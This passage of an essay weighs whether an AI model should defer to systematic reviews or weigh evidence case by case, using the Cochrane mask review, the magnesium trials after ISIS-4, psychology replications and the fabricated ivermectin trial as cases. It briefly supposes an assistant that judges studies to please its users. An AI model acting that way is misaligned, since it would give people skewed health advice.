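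Murad and colleagues also took systematic reviews off the top of the pyramid and drew them as a lens for looking at the studies underneath. One example is a meta-analysis of 112 reports on patients with a torn aorta. Death rates were 9% after a repair from inside the blood vessel, 19% after open surgery and 46% without an operation. But nobody had randomly assigned the patients to these treatments, and surgeons may well have chosen not to operate on the sickest. Murad and colleagues add that the American Heart Association gave evidence from meta-analyses its top grade, level A, yet under GRADE such evidence could be anything from high to very low certainty.

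*New evidence pyramid* supports only part of the case for weighing each case on its merits. It gives a reason not to trust a document because of its type, but someone who looks at studies through a review still relies on the reviewers to find and appraise them. An assistant could accept everything in the paper and still defer to each review as far as its certainty ratings allow.

### The masks review

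In January 2023, Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues (2023), in *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*, updated a Cochrane review that now covered 78 randomised trials of masks, hand-washing and other measures. Its main results included these:

| Comparison | Outcome | Trials | Participants | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
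| Medical masks or none | Flu-like or COVID-like illness | 9 | 276,917 | 0.95 (0.84–1.09) | Moderate |
| Medical masks or none | Flu or COVID-19 confirmed by a laboratory | 6 | 13,919 | 1.01 (0.72–1.42) | Moderate |
| N95 respirators or medical masks | Flu confirmed by a laboratory | 5 | 8,407 | 1.10 (0.90–1.34) | Moderate |
| Hand hygiene or none | Acute respiratory illness | 9 | 52,105 | 0.86 (0.81–0.90) | Moderate |

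N95 respirators are close-fitting masks that filter the air the wearer breathes in. The reviewers lowered the rating for flu-like illness because participants knew whether they were wearing masks, and the rating for confirmed infections because the interval was wide. Only two of the 12 trials comparing medical masks with no masks took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, one in Bangladesh and one in Denmark.

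Many commentators said the Cochrane review had shown that masks don't work. The Florida Department of Health (2023) listed the review among the research materials for a March committee meeting that discussed masks for schoolchildren. That month Soares-Weiser, then editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, called the commentators' interpretation "inaccurate and misleading" in Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023). The trials had tested whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses. Their results were inconclusive, and they could not settle whether wearing a mask protects people. In the trial with the most weight, 42.3% of people in the villages that received masks wore them, compared with 13.3% in the other villages.

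A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a mask halves the wearer's risk and protects nobody else. At those rates of mask-wearing, the risk ratio between the two groups of villages would be:

(1 − 0.5 × 0.423) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.133) = 0.84

This is the lower end of the review's interval for flu-like illness. If a mask reduced the wearer's risk by only a fifth, the ratio would be 0.94, almost the same as the pooled estimate. The calculation is only an illustration, because other trials had different rates of mask-wearing. But a finding of "little or no difference" in the trials is compatible with a worthwhile benefit for someone who wears a mask consistently.

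The review's wording was partly responsible for the commentators' mistake. For flu-like illness, the abstract concludes that masks "probably" make little or no difference. The plain-language summary uses "may" for the same result, and its key message is "We are uncertain". An assistant told to adopt the review's conclusion could therefore report any of three levels of confidence. Soares-Weiser apologised for the summary's wording and sought changes to both the summary and the abstract. In June 2024, after discussions with the authors, Cochrane announced that it was no longer seeking those changes.

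Critics also objected that the reviewers had set aside laboratory and mechanistic evidence. The surgical masks in the Bangladesh trial, for example, filtered 95% of fine particles in tests. Since COVID-19 spreads through the air, masks that filter this well should give some protection. Reviewers who included more types of evidence sometimes reached a more favourable conclusion. According to *Effectiveness of face masks for reducing transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, a review by Chou and colleagues that included observational studies found low-to-moderate strength evidence that masks help to prevent infection in the community.

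Jefferson and colleagues included observational studies until 2020, when they decided there were enough randomised trials to do without them. They explain that people who choose to wear masks probably take other precautions too, and differ from people who don't in ways that are hard to measure. That is a good reason to distrust observational studies of masks, but it has no bearing on laboratory tests of filtration. A better objection to those tests is that they don't measure leaks around the edges or how often people take their masks off. The philosopher Jeremy Howick defends comparative studies as superior to reasoning from mechanisms, according to Oxford Bibliographies' *Philosophy of Evidence-Based Medicine*. The trials of N95 respirators give Howick some support, since they found no clear advantage over medical masks against confirmed flu. The details of those trials still matter, because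 in one of them nurses had to wear their masks only near patients with a fever plus a cough or breathlessness.

If a user asks whether to wear a mask on a crowded train, an assistant that defers carefully would say that promoting masks probably made little difference in trials where many people didn't wear them, and that the review doesn't settle the user's question. An assistant that weighs all the evidence could add that a well-fitting mask worn for the whole trip probably gives some protection. The second answer is more useful, and it doesn't overrule the review, which didn't test that claim.

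### The argument from capability

Doctors came to rely on systematic reviews because they lacked the time and skill to weigh the trials themselves. Time is no obstacle for AI models, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Supporters of case-by-case weighing can therefore argue that the original reason for stopping at a summary no longer applies. Anyone who has the trials can calculate the summary and also see details it omits. For example, a risk ratio of 0.95 for masks doesn't show what share of the villagers in a trial wore them.

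A reader who goes back to the studies can also catch reviewers' mistakes. In *The view from the top of the hierarchy of evidence*, Nettle (2019) examined a meta-analysis of psychiatric disorders and telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Four of its five studies of post-traumatic stress disorder found that patients' telomeres were shorter by about half a standard deviation or less. The figure for the fifth was almost five standard deviations, which is far too large to be plausible. A capable assistant could check every number in a meta-analysis this way before relying on it, which few human readers would have the patience for.

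The argument depends on the assistant having all the evidence the reviewers had, but reviewers sometimes obtain unpublished results. Stegenga cites research on SSRIs for childhood depression. In the published studies, the benefits of some of the drugs appeared to outweigh the risks, but not when researchers added the unpublished studies. A model that read every published paper perfectly would have given the wrong answer. In such a case, the principle of total evidence favours the review.

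### How supporters of default deference answer

Supporters of default deference can reply that discretion lets bias in. In 1986 Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate, reviewed the evidence that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds. He cited dozens of his own studies and none of the several published studies that contradicted them. Ordinary readers can be biased too. In an experiment Stegenga describes, women read an article about the dangers of caffeine to women, and those who consumed caffeine found it less convincing than those who didn't. An assistant that has learned to please its users might judge the same article less convincing when the user drinks coffee.

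Carnap's principle gives little protection against this, because it requires people to consider all the evidence but gives no rule for how much weight each piece deserves. Aldous, Dancis and colleagues (2024) blame the pyramid for leading people to ignore much of the evidence during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in *Wheel Replacing Pyramid* they propose replacing it with a "totality of evidence" wheel. They developed the wheel with repurposed drugs in mind, and the paper's keywords include ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that did little or nothing for COVID-19 patients in large randomised trials. Somebody who wanted to recommend ivermectin anyway could cite almost any favourable case report as part of the total evidence.

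Holman suggests that violating the principle of total evidence may sometimes be rational for practical reasons. An assistant that tends to give weak studies too much weight might answer more accurately if it left them out, just as a judge may keep unreliable testimony from a jury. Supporters of weighing would rather correct the tendency than withhold the evidence, but correcting it requires a way to measure it.

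A model's skill in mathematics also doesn't show that it can appraise trials well. A computer can check a proof line by line, so a model in training can learn from each mistake. No such check exists for the judgement that heart patients treated before 1999 are a poor guide to patients now. Experts may disagree about it for years, and a model that gets it wrong may never be corrected. Appraising a trial also depends on knowledge that may not appear in the report, such as how a hospital actually assigned patients to treatments or which outcomes the investigators measured but left out. A model's judgement of evidence therefore needs to be tested separately from its mathematics.

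## The case for deferring with stated exceptions

Even an assistant that judges trials poorly can look up when a review's search ended, or check whether a journal has retracted one of the studies it included. Conditional deference makes exceptions mostly for facts of this kind, so finding a dissenter persuasive is not enough to justify one.

Reviewers make a similar decision when they ask whether an old review needs updating. Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *When and how to update systematic reviews*, describe a review as a snapshot of knowledge at its last search, and warn that one without the newest studies could mislead. A developer could draw on their guidance, and on research into bias and conflicting reviews, for a list of five exceptions:

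- A large, sound new study appeared after the reviewers finished their search.
- The reviewers rated their own finding as low or very low certainty.
- Journals have retracted studies that the reviewers included.
- The user's question falls outside the population the reviewers studied.
- Another sound review disagrees.

### Why these five

A systematic review cannot account for trials done after it was written. Garner and colleagues give the example of Cochrane's review of steroids for women in premature labour, which seemed to settle that the drugs help infants. In 2015, a large trial in low- and middle-income countries showed that promoting the treatment increased deaths among newborns. An assistant advising a clinic in one of those countries could do serious harm by repeating the older conclusion.

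An old search date alone is a weak reason to depart from a review. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 Cochrane reviews from 2010. By June 2017 reviewers had updated 293 of them, and the conclusion changed in only eight of the 204 updates that included a meta-analysis of the main outcome. Reviews that nobody updated may have aged differently, but the assistant should probably look for a specific new study rather than distrust every old review. The study must also be able to change the answer. When a trial of two million children confirmed that community deworming did not affect mortality, Cochrane's reviewers added it for credibility, and their conclusion stayed the same.

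The exception for low certainty takes reviewers at their word, since they have already warned that their estimate could be well off.

If a journal retracts a study, Garner and colleagues advise reviewers to find out why, remove the study if its data were fabricated, and consider whether to remove the same author's other work. An assistant can at least check how much the review's conclusion depended on the retracted study, since losing a trial with 2% of the weight hardly matters.

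Official bodies already make exceptions when some studies are more relevant to their patients than others. In 2002 Britain's National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE) recommended routine injections of anti-D, which stop a pregnant woman with Rhesus-negative blood from forming antibodies that could harm a later baby. Its assessors had found 11 studies on the subject, but NICE relied mainly on two that had tested the intended dose in British women pregnant for the first time. An assistant has a similar reason to set a review aside when the user is 82 and the review's trials enrolled nobody over 65.

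The last exception is unavoidable, because an instruction to defer does not help when two reviews disagree. Lunny, Thirugnanasampanthar and colleagues (2022), in *How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews?*, mention 24 reviews of vitamin D and fractures, many with conflicting results. They tested the Jadad algorithm, a 1997 flowchart for choosing between such reviews, by repeating 21 published uses of it. Their choice of review differed from the original in 13 cases, although the findings pointed in the same direction in 18 of the 21. They advise preferring reviews that are closest to the question, most recent, most comprehensive and least at risk of bias. These criteria can favour different reviews, as they do for the heart-attack patient.

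### How far a new study should move the answer

When an exception applies, the assistant still has to decide how far to move. It can treat the review and the new study as two estimates of the same effect, each of them uncertain because of chance and because of flaws that a larger sample would not fix. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, extended the inverse-variance method to cover both. In a simplified form, each estimate yᵢ has a total variance of

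vᵢ = sᵢ² + bᵢ²

where sᵢ² is the sampling variance and bᵢ² is an allowance for bias and age. The combined estimate is

Σ(yᵢ/vᵢ) / Σ(1/vᵢ)

If assessors expect a bias to run in a particular direction, Turner and colleagues also subtract the expected amount from yᵢ.

Suppose a review puts a treatment's log risk ratio at −0.20, a risk ratio of 0.82, with a total variance of 0.01. Its weight is 1/0.01, or 100. A small new trial then finds +0.30, a ratio of 1.35, with a total variance of 0.13 and so a weight of 7.7. The combined estimate is

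(100 × −0.20 + 7.7 × 0.30) / 107.7 = −0.16

Now suppose the new trial is large and finds +0.05, with a total variance of 0.0025 and a weight of 400. The combined estimate is

(100 × −0.20 + 400 × 0.05) / 500 = 0.00

If 100 in 1,000 patients would die without the treatment, the three policies predict these numbers of deaths with it:

| Policy | After the small trial | After the large trial |
|---|---|---|
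| Always believe the review | 82 | 82 |
| Always believe the newest study | 135 | 105 |
| Weight by precision | 85 | 100 |

An assistant that always believed the newest study would tell patients that the treatment kills 35 in 1,000, based on a small trial whose result is compatible with any ratio from about 0.67 to 2.74. Always believing the review would avoid that mistake, but the assistant would still tell patients to expect a benefit after the large trial's results had offset the one the review found.

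The allowance also lets the assistant account for the age of the beta-blocker trials. Cochrane's result for deaths has a sampling variance of about 0.003 and REBOOT's about 0.013, so without an allowance the older trials get most of the weight. Adding 0.04 to Cochrane's variance assumes that the old risk ratio could easily be off by a fifth in either direction for present-day patients. The older trials then get less than a quarter of the weight, and the combined ratio is about 1.00. Whether the drug appears to save lives can therefore depend entirely on the size of the allowance, which nobody has measured.

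### Where the allowance comes from

Turner and colleagues based their allowances on expert judgement. They first described an ideal version of each study. They compared the real study with the ideal one to find flaws in its conduct, and the ideal study with the question at hand to find differences in patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes. For each problem, an assessor marked a range that they judged twice as likely to contain the resulting bias as to miss it.

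They tried this on eight of the anti-D studies. The combined odds ratio fell only from 0.28 to 0.25, but its variance almost tripled. The four assessors' separate estimates ranged from 0.25 to 0.31. These are reassuringly close, but all four assessors had co-written the paper and had agreed beforehand on the flaws in each study.

The largest study lost the most influence because chance error is small in a large trial, so an allowance for bias makes up much of its total variance. In the invented example, adding 0.01 to each trial's variance would reduce the small trial's weight only from 7.7 to 7.1, but the large trial's from 400 to 80. The combined risk ratio after the large trial would then be 0.91 instead of 1.00. The exception for new studies therefore has to require that a study be sound as well as large.

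Another possible source is the record of past trials. Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*, cite an analysis of 228 meta-analyses in which poor randomisation and lack of blinding exaggerated effects by about 10% on average. They asked 12 reviewers and methodologists to estimate the bias in individual trials. When the assessors worked unaided, differences between the trials accounted for 16% of the variation in their estimates for one set of trials and 19% for another. Most of the rest came from differences between the assessors. When the assessors could see how large the bias had been in similar past trials, differences between the trials accounted for 65% and 79% of the variation. The assessors may have agreed more because they all anchored on the same figures, so this does not show that their estimates were more accurate.

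The source used to adjust an estimate sometimes matters. Rhodes and colleagues began with an odds ratio of 0.58 for an antibody treatment to prevent sepsis in premature babies. Adjusting it using expert opinion gave 0.67, while using past data gave 0.78. For antidepressants in people with physical illnesses, every method gave nearly the same result.

Turner and colleagues point out that past data also cannot supply the allowance for relevance, because relevance depends on the question being asked. No database records how much the results of 1970s heart trials would differ in today's patients. A supporter of the old review can therefore set the allowance near zero, and a critic can make it large, without breaking a rule of statistics.

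An assistant can partly avoid the dispute by calculating how large the allowance would have to be to change the answer. Rhodes and colleagues mention a similar method for finding which trials deserve close assessment. After the small trial, the review's total variance would have to rise from 0.01 to about 0.087 before the combined estimate stopped favouring the treatment. Few assessors would make an allowance that large, so the assistant can answer with some confidence. After the large trial, the combined estimate is exactly no effect, and any change to the allowance moves it in one direction or the other. The assistant should then say that the evidence does not show whether the treatment helps.

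### Whether the exceptions swallow the rule

A critic could object that reviewers give low ratings so often that the assistant would hardly ever defer. *Study results from journals with a higher impact factor* reports that, of 986 meta-analyses in Cochrane reviews, 2.6% had a high rating and 7.7% a moderate one. *GRADE Use in Evidence Syntheses Published in High-Impact-Factor Gynecology and Obstetrics Journals* found that 71% of 946 ratings were low or very low. Many reviewers give no rating. Only 6.6% of the public health reviews studied in *Characteristics of the sources, evaluation, and grading of the certainty of evidence* had one.

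If a low rating alone let the assistant set the review aside, conditional deference would be the same as case-by-case weighing. Supporters can answer that a low rating is a reason to be less confident in the review's conclusion, but that the assistant still needs better evidence before it switches to a different one. Suppose low certainty raises the variance of the invented review from 0.01 to 0.04. The small trial then moves the risk ratio from 0.82 to 0.92, which still indicates a benefit, though a weaker one, while the trial alone indicates harm. A newspaper column with no data would not change the ratio.

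This answer works for the low-certainty exception, but the word "sound" remains a problem. An assistant that tends to please users could call a user's favourite trial sound, just as it could when weighing each case on its merits. Fixed rules may not solve this. Garner and colleagues concluded that "mechanical rules appear unworkable" for deciding when to update a review, though reviewers have had decades to develop them. Conditional deference still leaves less room for favouring the user's view than open-ended weighing does, because anyone can check a search date, a retraction or a published rating. A tester can therefore catch an assistant that claims an exception without grounds.

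Any list of exceptions will also leave something out. None of the five covers a review that reports more deaths than patients, or one in which a typing error changes the pooled result. A developer could add an exception for demonstrable errors, and others later, but each addition gives the assistant more discretion.

Assistants may also fail to depart from a source when they should. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) tested whether models could revise an old guideline recommendation. One condition gave them the newer guideline's evidence and explicitly asked for an update. Overall, the paper found systematic failures. A list of exceptions will achieve little if a model recognises that one applies but still repeats the old advice.

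### One answer or a dispute

Someone deciding whether to take a drug usually wants one answer, but leaving out a dispute that could change that answer would mislead them. Journalists face the same problem. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes an alternative to giving both sides equal time, in which each position gets weight in proportion to the amount of evidence that supports it.

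The precision weights are a rough guide to how much emphasis each source should get. In the invented example, the small trial has 7% of the weight, so the assistant should give the review's conclusion and mention the trial briefly if the user brought it up or is likely to come across it. With the large trial, which has 80% of the weight, the assistant should first say that the treatment probably makes little difference, then explain why an older review found a benefit. Counting the experts or papers on each side would be a worse guide, since ten papers may all discuss the same trial.

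Overemphasizing a minority view can do harm. *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen in which people who read that 80% of scientists agreed, rather than 98%, became less supportive of environmental policies. Readers also seem to give little weight to a dissenter's expertise. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, average belief in a scientific claim was 5.94 when the person disputing it had relevant expertise and 6.24 when they had none. An assistant that reports a dispute should therefore say how much support each side has. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, with more than 10,000 participants, found that telling people the level of agreement corrected their misperceptions of it and slightly shifted their beliefs.

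### Whether users hear any caveat as doubt

A developer might still prefer a single confident answer, fearing that users will take any caveat to mean scientists know nothing. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some participants read a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Others also read a numerical range, or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence by 0.55. When the researchers put a range into a live BBC News article, they detected no loss of trust. However, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which giving a range for future COVID-19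 deaths lowered general trust in scientists.

Caveats about the quality of evidence more clearly reduce trust. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about eye protection against COVID-19. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted it 0.25 standard deviations less than people who saw no quality label, and thought eye protection less effective. But people who saw no label responded much like people told that the quality was high. If the evidence is weak, people should lose some trust in it, and an assistant that omits the caveat encourages more trust than the evidence deserves.

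Other readers barely react to caveats. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020) gave Germans a summary of research on an invented tinnitus drug. One version listed three problems: the studies were small, all participants had been exposed to loud noise at work, and the manufacturer had withheld some results. Of the people who read this version, 47% still thought the drug might help, compared with 56% of those who read about only two of the problems.

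Wording affects how many people understand the uncertainty. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, gave people in the United States and Norway a summary of a trial of wearing glasses to prevent COVID-19. Without an explicit statement of uncertainty, 21% of the Americans and 42% of the Norwegians correctly understood how unsure the benefit was. A plain-language statement raised these figures to 37% and 53%. GRADE's standard wording raised the American figure to 33% and made no difference in Norway. Adding a margin of error helped more people understand how imprecise the result was, but at most 36% of any group did.

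An assistant that follows a review should therefore translate phrases like "may reduce" instead of copying them. These experiments tested short written texts, however, and a user can ask an assistant to explain an unclear answer.

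## How often reviews prove wrong when better studies arrive

All three views depend on how often reviews are wrong. Researchers have tested this by comparing reviews with later studies that were larger and better. These comparisons mostly identify reviews whose evidence was misleading from the start, rather than ones that were right when they appeared and later went out of date.

### Meta-analyses against later large trials

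*Discrepancies between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials* (LeLorier, Grégoire and colleagues, 1997) is the best-known comparison in medicine. LeLorier and colleagues collected randomised trials with at least 1,000 patients that four leading journals had published between 1991 and 1994, then looked for earlier meta-analyses of the same treatments in similar patients. They matched 12 trials with 19 meta-analyses, which had 40 outcomes in common. They called a result positive if patients did significantly better with the treatment and negative if they did not, and they took the large trial's result as the truth.

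By this standard, 32% of the meta-analyses' positive results were wrong, and so were 33% of the negative ones. These percentages correspond to 6 of 19 and 7 of 21. A doctor who trusted the meta-analyses would have adopted some useless treatments and rejected about as many useful ones. But the error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error:

| What counts as an error | Outcomes, out of 40 |
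|---|---|
| One result was statistically significant and the other was not | 13 |
| The two estimates pointed in opposite directions | 8 |
| The two estimates differed significantly from each other | 5 |
| Both results were significant, in opposite directions | 0 |

The top row makes the problem look worse than it is. Suppose a meta-analysis gives a risk ratio of 0.85, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.99, and a trial gives 0.90, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.01. Only the meta-analysis result is statistically significant, but the two estimates are similar. Chance alone would produce about two of the five significant differences in the third row.

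Large trials also disagree with each other. Among 289 pairs of large trials that tested the same treatment on the same outcome in similar patients, 27% gave significantly different results. The conclusions of those pairs had a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.35 for the meta-analyses and trials that LeLorier and colleagues compared. Some apparent errors in meta-analyses are therefore probably the ordinary disagreement between good studies.

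Other comparisons gave similar or slightly better results. LeLorier and colleagues describe an earlier test by Villar and colleagues, who removed the largest trial from each of 30 Cochrane meta-analyses on pregnancy and birth and checked whether the remaining trials predicted its result. Agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.46 and 0.53. *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials* found that the results of small and large trials were usually compatible. Of the 15 disagreements, ten had a plausible explanation, most often that patients in the control groups had different levels of risk. Publication bias was a likely cause of only one.

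All these figures come from the 1990s. Journals have since started requiring investigators to register trials in advance, which makes unwelcome results harder to hide, so recent reviews may be wrong less often.

### Magnesium after a heart attack

In the early 1990s, magnesium looked like a cheap way to save lives after a heart attack. Infusions limited heart muscle damage in animals, and eight small randomised trials suggested the infusions cut patients' deaths by about half. A larger British trial, LIMIT-2, then found a reduction of about a quarter. In 1993 three of the researchers behind this evidence published an article whose title called magnesium "effective, safe, simple, and inexpensive".

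*ISIS-4* (ISIS-4 Collaborative Group, 1995) reported a much larger test. Investigators in 1,086 hospitals randomly assigned patients to a 24-hour magnesium infusion or none. Within five weeks, 7.64% of the magnesium group and 7.24% of the control group had died. Magnesium also caused about 12 extra cases of heart failure per 1,000 patients.

| Evidence | Patients | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|
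| Eight small trials, pooled | about 1,000 | about 50% lower |
| LIMIT-2 | over 2,000 | about 25% lower |
| ISIS-4 | 58,050 | odds 6% higher (95% interval: no change to 12% higher) |

LeLorier and colleagues counted magnesium among the meta-analyses' successes. Their search for trials ended in 1994, before the main ISIS-4 report, when the only large trial was LIMIT-2, whose result agreed with the meta-analysis. Fewer than 200 people died in the first month of LIMIT-2, and its confidence interval ran from a halving of deaths to no real difference. A "large" trial of 2,000 patients can therefore appear to confirm a meta-analysis that is wrong.

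Supporters of magnesium replied that the ISIS-4 doctors had given it too late. They believed magnesium protects heart muscle from the damage that occurs when blood flow returns, so it has to be in the blood before clot-dissolving drugs reopen the artery. ISIS-4 doctors generally waited until the first hour or so of clot-dissolving treatment was over, and half of the patients entered the trial more than eight hours after their symptoms began. Critics also thought the death rate was too low for magnesium to make a difference.

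ISIS-4 was big enough for its investigators to check each of these points. Among more than 23,000 patients who entered within six hours, 7.9% died with magnesium and 7.6% without it. Among more than 17,000 who had no clot-dissolving drug, 9.3% died in each group. Even among the patients at highest risk who entered early, slightly more died with magnesium. Before anyone knew the ISIS-4 results, the LIMIT-2 team had also concluded that the delay before treatment made no difference.

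Another trial, MAGIC, tested the argument about timing. *Magnesium in Coronaries (MAGIC)*, a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, reports that investigators randomly assigned 6,213 high-risk patients to early magnesium or a placebo and found no effect on deaths within 30 days. The investigators published their results in 2002, so for seven years a well-informed reader could have defended the old meta-analysis with a plausible biological argument that turned out to be wrong.

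### Why the small trials agreed with each other

Cochrane's 2007 review *Intravenous magnesium for acute myocardial infarction* found that some magnesium trials with unfavourable results had not been published. The published results therefore agreed partly because those trials were missing.

Reviewers can look for missing trials with a funnel plot, a graph of each trial's result against its size or precision. If no trials are missing, the large ones cluster near the true effect and the small ones scatter evenly on both sides. A lopsided plot suggests that small trials with disappointing results were never published. In the 1990s, funnel plots were lopsided for 38% of the meta-analyses in leading general medical journals, but only 13% of Cochrane's.

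Missing trials are only one cause of small-study effects, the tendency of small trials to show larger benefits than big ones. *Misleading meta-analysis* suggests that careless data handling, which is probably less common in large, well-monitored trials, could also make the plot lopsided. In its example, one paper mentioned only eight deaths of a certain kind over 22 months, although an earlier paper had reported more in the first nine months. It also lists two other treatments with misleading reviews, nitrates for heart attacks and aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. For aspirin, LeLorier and colleagues compared a clearly favourable meta-analysis of 394 patients, on whether the drug prevents poor growth in the womb, with a negative trial of 9,364.

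The ISIS-4 investigators argue that readers had good reason to doubt the magnesium result even before their trial. A study of 1,000 heart-attack patients can produce a highly significant result only if the apparent effect is enormous, and few new drugs halve the death rate in patients who already receive good treatment. In a study of 100,000 patients, a believable saving of five lives per 1,000 can be just as statistically significant. An assistant could have used this argument in 1993, but only if it weighed each case on its merits instead of simply adopting the meta-analysis's conclusion.

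Small trials are sometimes right. ISIS-4 also tested captopril, a blood-pressure drug, which reduced deaths from 7.69% to 7.19%. When pooled, the smaller trials of captopril and similar drugs had shown almost the same proportional benefit as the large trials.

### How a review can contain the right trial and the wrong number

Cochrane's 2007 review included ISIS-4 among its 26 trials, but the result still depended on how the reviewers averaged them. A fixed-effect analysis, which assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect, gave an odds ratio for early death of 0.99. A random-effects analysis gave 0.66, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.82, which would mean that magnesium cuts the odds of death by a third.

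The formula for the weights explains the gap. With more than 4,000 deaths, ISIS-4's log odds ratio has a variance of about 0.001, so its fixed-effect weight is 1/0.001, or 1,000. A small trial with 20 deaths has a variance of about 0.2 and a weight of 5. If the random-effects model's extra term for differences between trials is 0.2, the weights become

1 / (0.001 + 0.2) = 5.0 for ISIS-4

1 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 2.5 for the small trial

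Under the random-effects model, ISIS-4 gets twice as much weight as the small trial instead of 200 times as much, so two dozen small trials can easily outweigh it. If the small trials differ from ISIS-4 because they are biased, the model gives that bias more influence.

The reviewers questioned the second figure and concluded that magnesium was unlikely to reduce deaths in most patients, though they remained unsure about low doses and about people who had no clot-dissolving treatment. An assistant that defers to a review should follow the reviewers' reasoned conclusion, because the pooled figure alone can be badly wrong.

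Reviewers may not agree on that conclusion. *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* found that several reviewers given the same magnesium data reached conflicting conclusions. The more the trials' results varied, the more the reviewers disagreed.

### Psychology's multi-laboratory tests

Psychologists can test meta-analyses more cleanly, because many laboratories can run the same experiment to a plan they registered in advance. In 2020 Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared meta-analyses of 15 psychological effects with such replications. On average, the meta-analyses' estimates were about three times as large as the replications'.

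Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalysed the same 15 pairs. They found that the meta-analyses still carried useful information, because effects that were large in the meta-analyses also tended to be large in the replications. The correlation was 0.72, though with only 15 pairs its interval ran from 0.32 to 0.90. If effects are measured in standard deviations, the line that best fitted the data was

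replication effect = 0.80 × meta-analytic effect − 0.18

A meta-analytic effect of 0.40 would thus predict an effect of 0.14 in a careful replication. An effect of 0.80 would predict 0.46.

Kvarven and colleagues suspected that publication bias and selective analysis had inflated the meta-analyses' estimates. Lewis and colleagues tested whether publication bias could explain the whole gap between the meta-analyses and the replications. They took 13 of the meta-analyses and removed every significant result in the expected direction, as if those studies had been published only because of their results. The average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in 8 of the 13 cases the meta-analysis still gave a larger estimate than the replication.

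They suggest that small details of method also matter. Two of them repeated an experiment on how people learn categories and found an effect of 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original study. After they removed several minor differences from the original procedure, the effect rose to 0.71. Multi-laboratory projects may have similar problems, since they usually give every laboratory the same materials. One project tested whether imagining a conversation with a member of another group makes people more willing to meet members of that group. British researchers had designed the task around British Muslims, but 34 of the 35 laboratories, spread over nine countries, used "Muslim" as the other group regardless of local attitudes.

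This explanation is plausible for some effects, but it doesn't fully justify the meta-analyses' estimates. The worst-case test assumes that the remaining, non-significant results are unbiased, but poor experimental design could inflate those too. And if an effect appears only when researchers tailor the materials to their participants, users should still expect a smaller effect in ordinary life than the meta-analysis suggests.

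### Ivermectin and fabricated trials

Publication bias keeps real results out of reviews, which can also include fabricated ones. Pooling does not protect against fabrication, because it gives a trial the same weight whether or not its patients existed.

Ivermectin became a popular treatment for COVID-19 partly because of one such trial. In late 2020, a team in Egypt led by Ahmed Elgazzar posted one of the largest randomised trials of the drug at the time. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* describes the trial's results as remarkable, with death rates more than 90% lower in patients who took ivermectin. Many reviewers included the trial. In a widely shared review by the American doctor Pierre Kory and colleagues, it supplied more hospital patients than any other trial and made every meta-analysis look more favourable to the drug.

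Outsiders then obtained the trial's raw data. According to *Ivermectin*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, some patients appeared to have died before the trial started, and others looked like repeated copies of the same four people. The website hosting the paper withdrew it in July 2021.

Kory's team recalculated their results without the withdrawn trial and reported little change. But *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* found that they had also added three new studies and removed another without saying so. The recalculation therefore did not show how much the withdrawn trial had affected the results.

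Reviewers who examined the data more closely reached less favourable conclusions. *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* (Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2022) covered four randomised trials. The reviewers judged one potentially fraudulent and two at high risk of bias, and found no significant effect on confirmed infections. *Efficacy of Ivermectin, Chloroquine/Hydroxychloroquine, and Azithromycin in Managing COVID-19*, a 2024 review of late-stage trials, reported that most studies found no significant benefit in treatment either.

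Some of the favourable trials may have been honest. The meta-analysis *Comparison of Trials Using Ivermectin for COVID-19* left out trials suspected of fraud and pooled 12 others with 3,901 patients. Their results for deaths depended on how common strongyloidiasis was in the region, with no evidence that ivermectin prevented deaths where the infection was rare. Strongyloidiasis is caused by a parasitic worm that ivermectin kills. It can become deadly when doctors give steroids, a standard treatment for severe COVID-19. Ivermectin could therefore have saved some lives where many people carry the worm, without acting against the virus.

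The case also shows why an assistant should pay attention to certainty ratings. *Ivermectin under scrutiny* describes four early meta-analyses, three of which reported fewer deaths in at least some patients. Two of those three rated their evidence very low, and the third judged most of its studies to be at high risk of bias. The fourth found no benefit in mostly mild cases. Cochrane's review, which appeared two weeks after the withdrawal, concluded that the evidence was too uncertain to tell whether ivermectin worked. In early 2021, an assistant that repeated only the headline results would have recommended the drug, while one that also reported these ratings would have told users that nobody knew whether it worked.

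### Screening out trials that never happened

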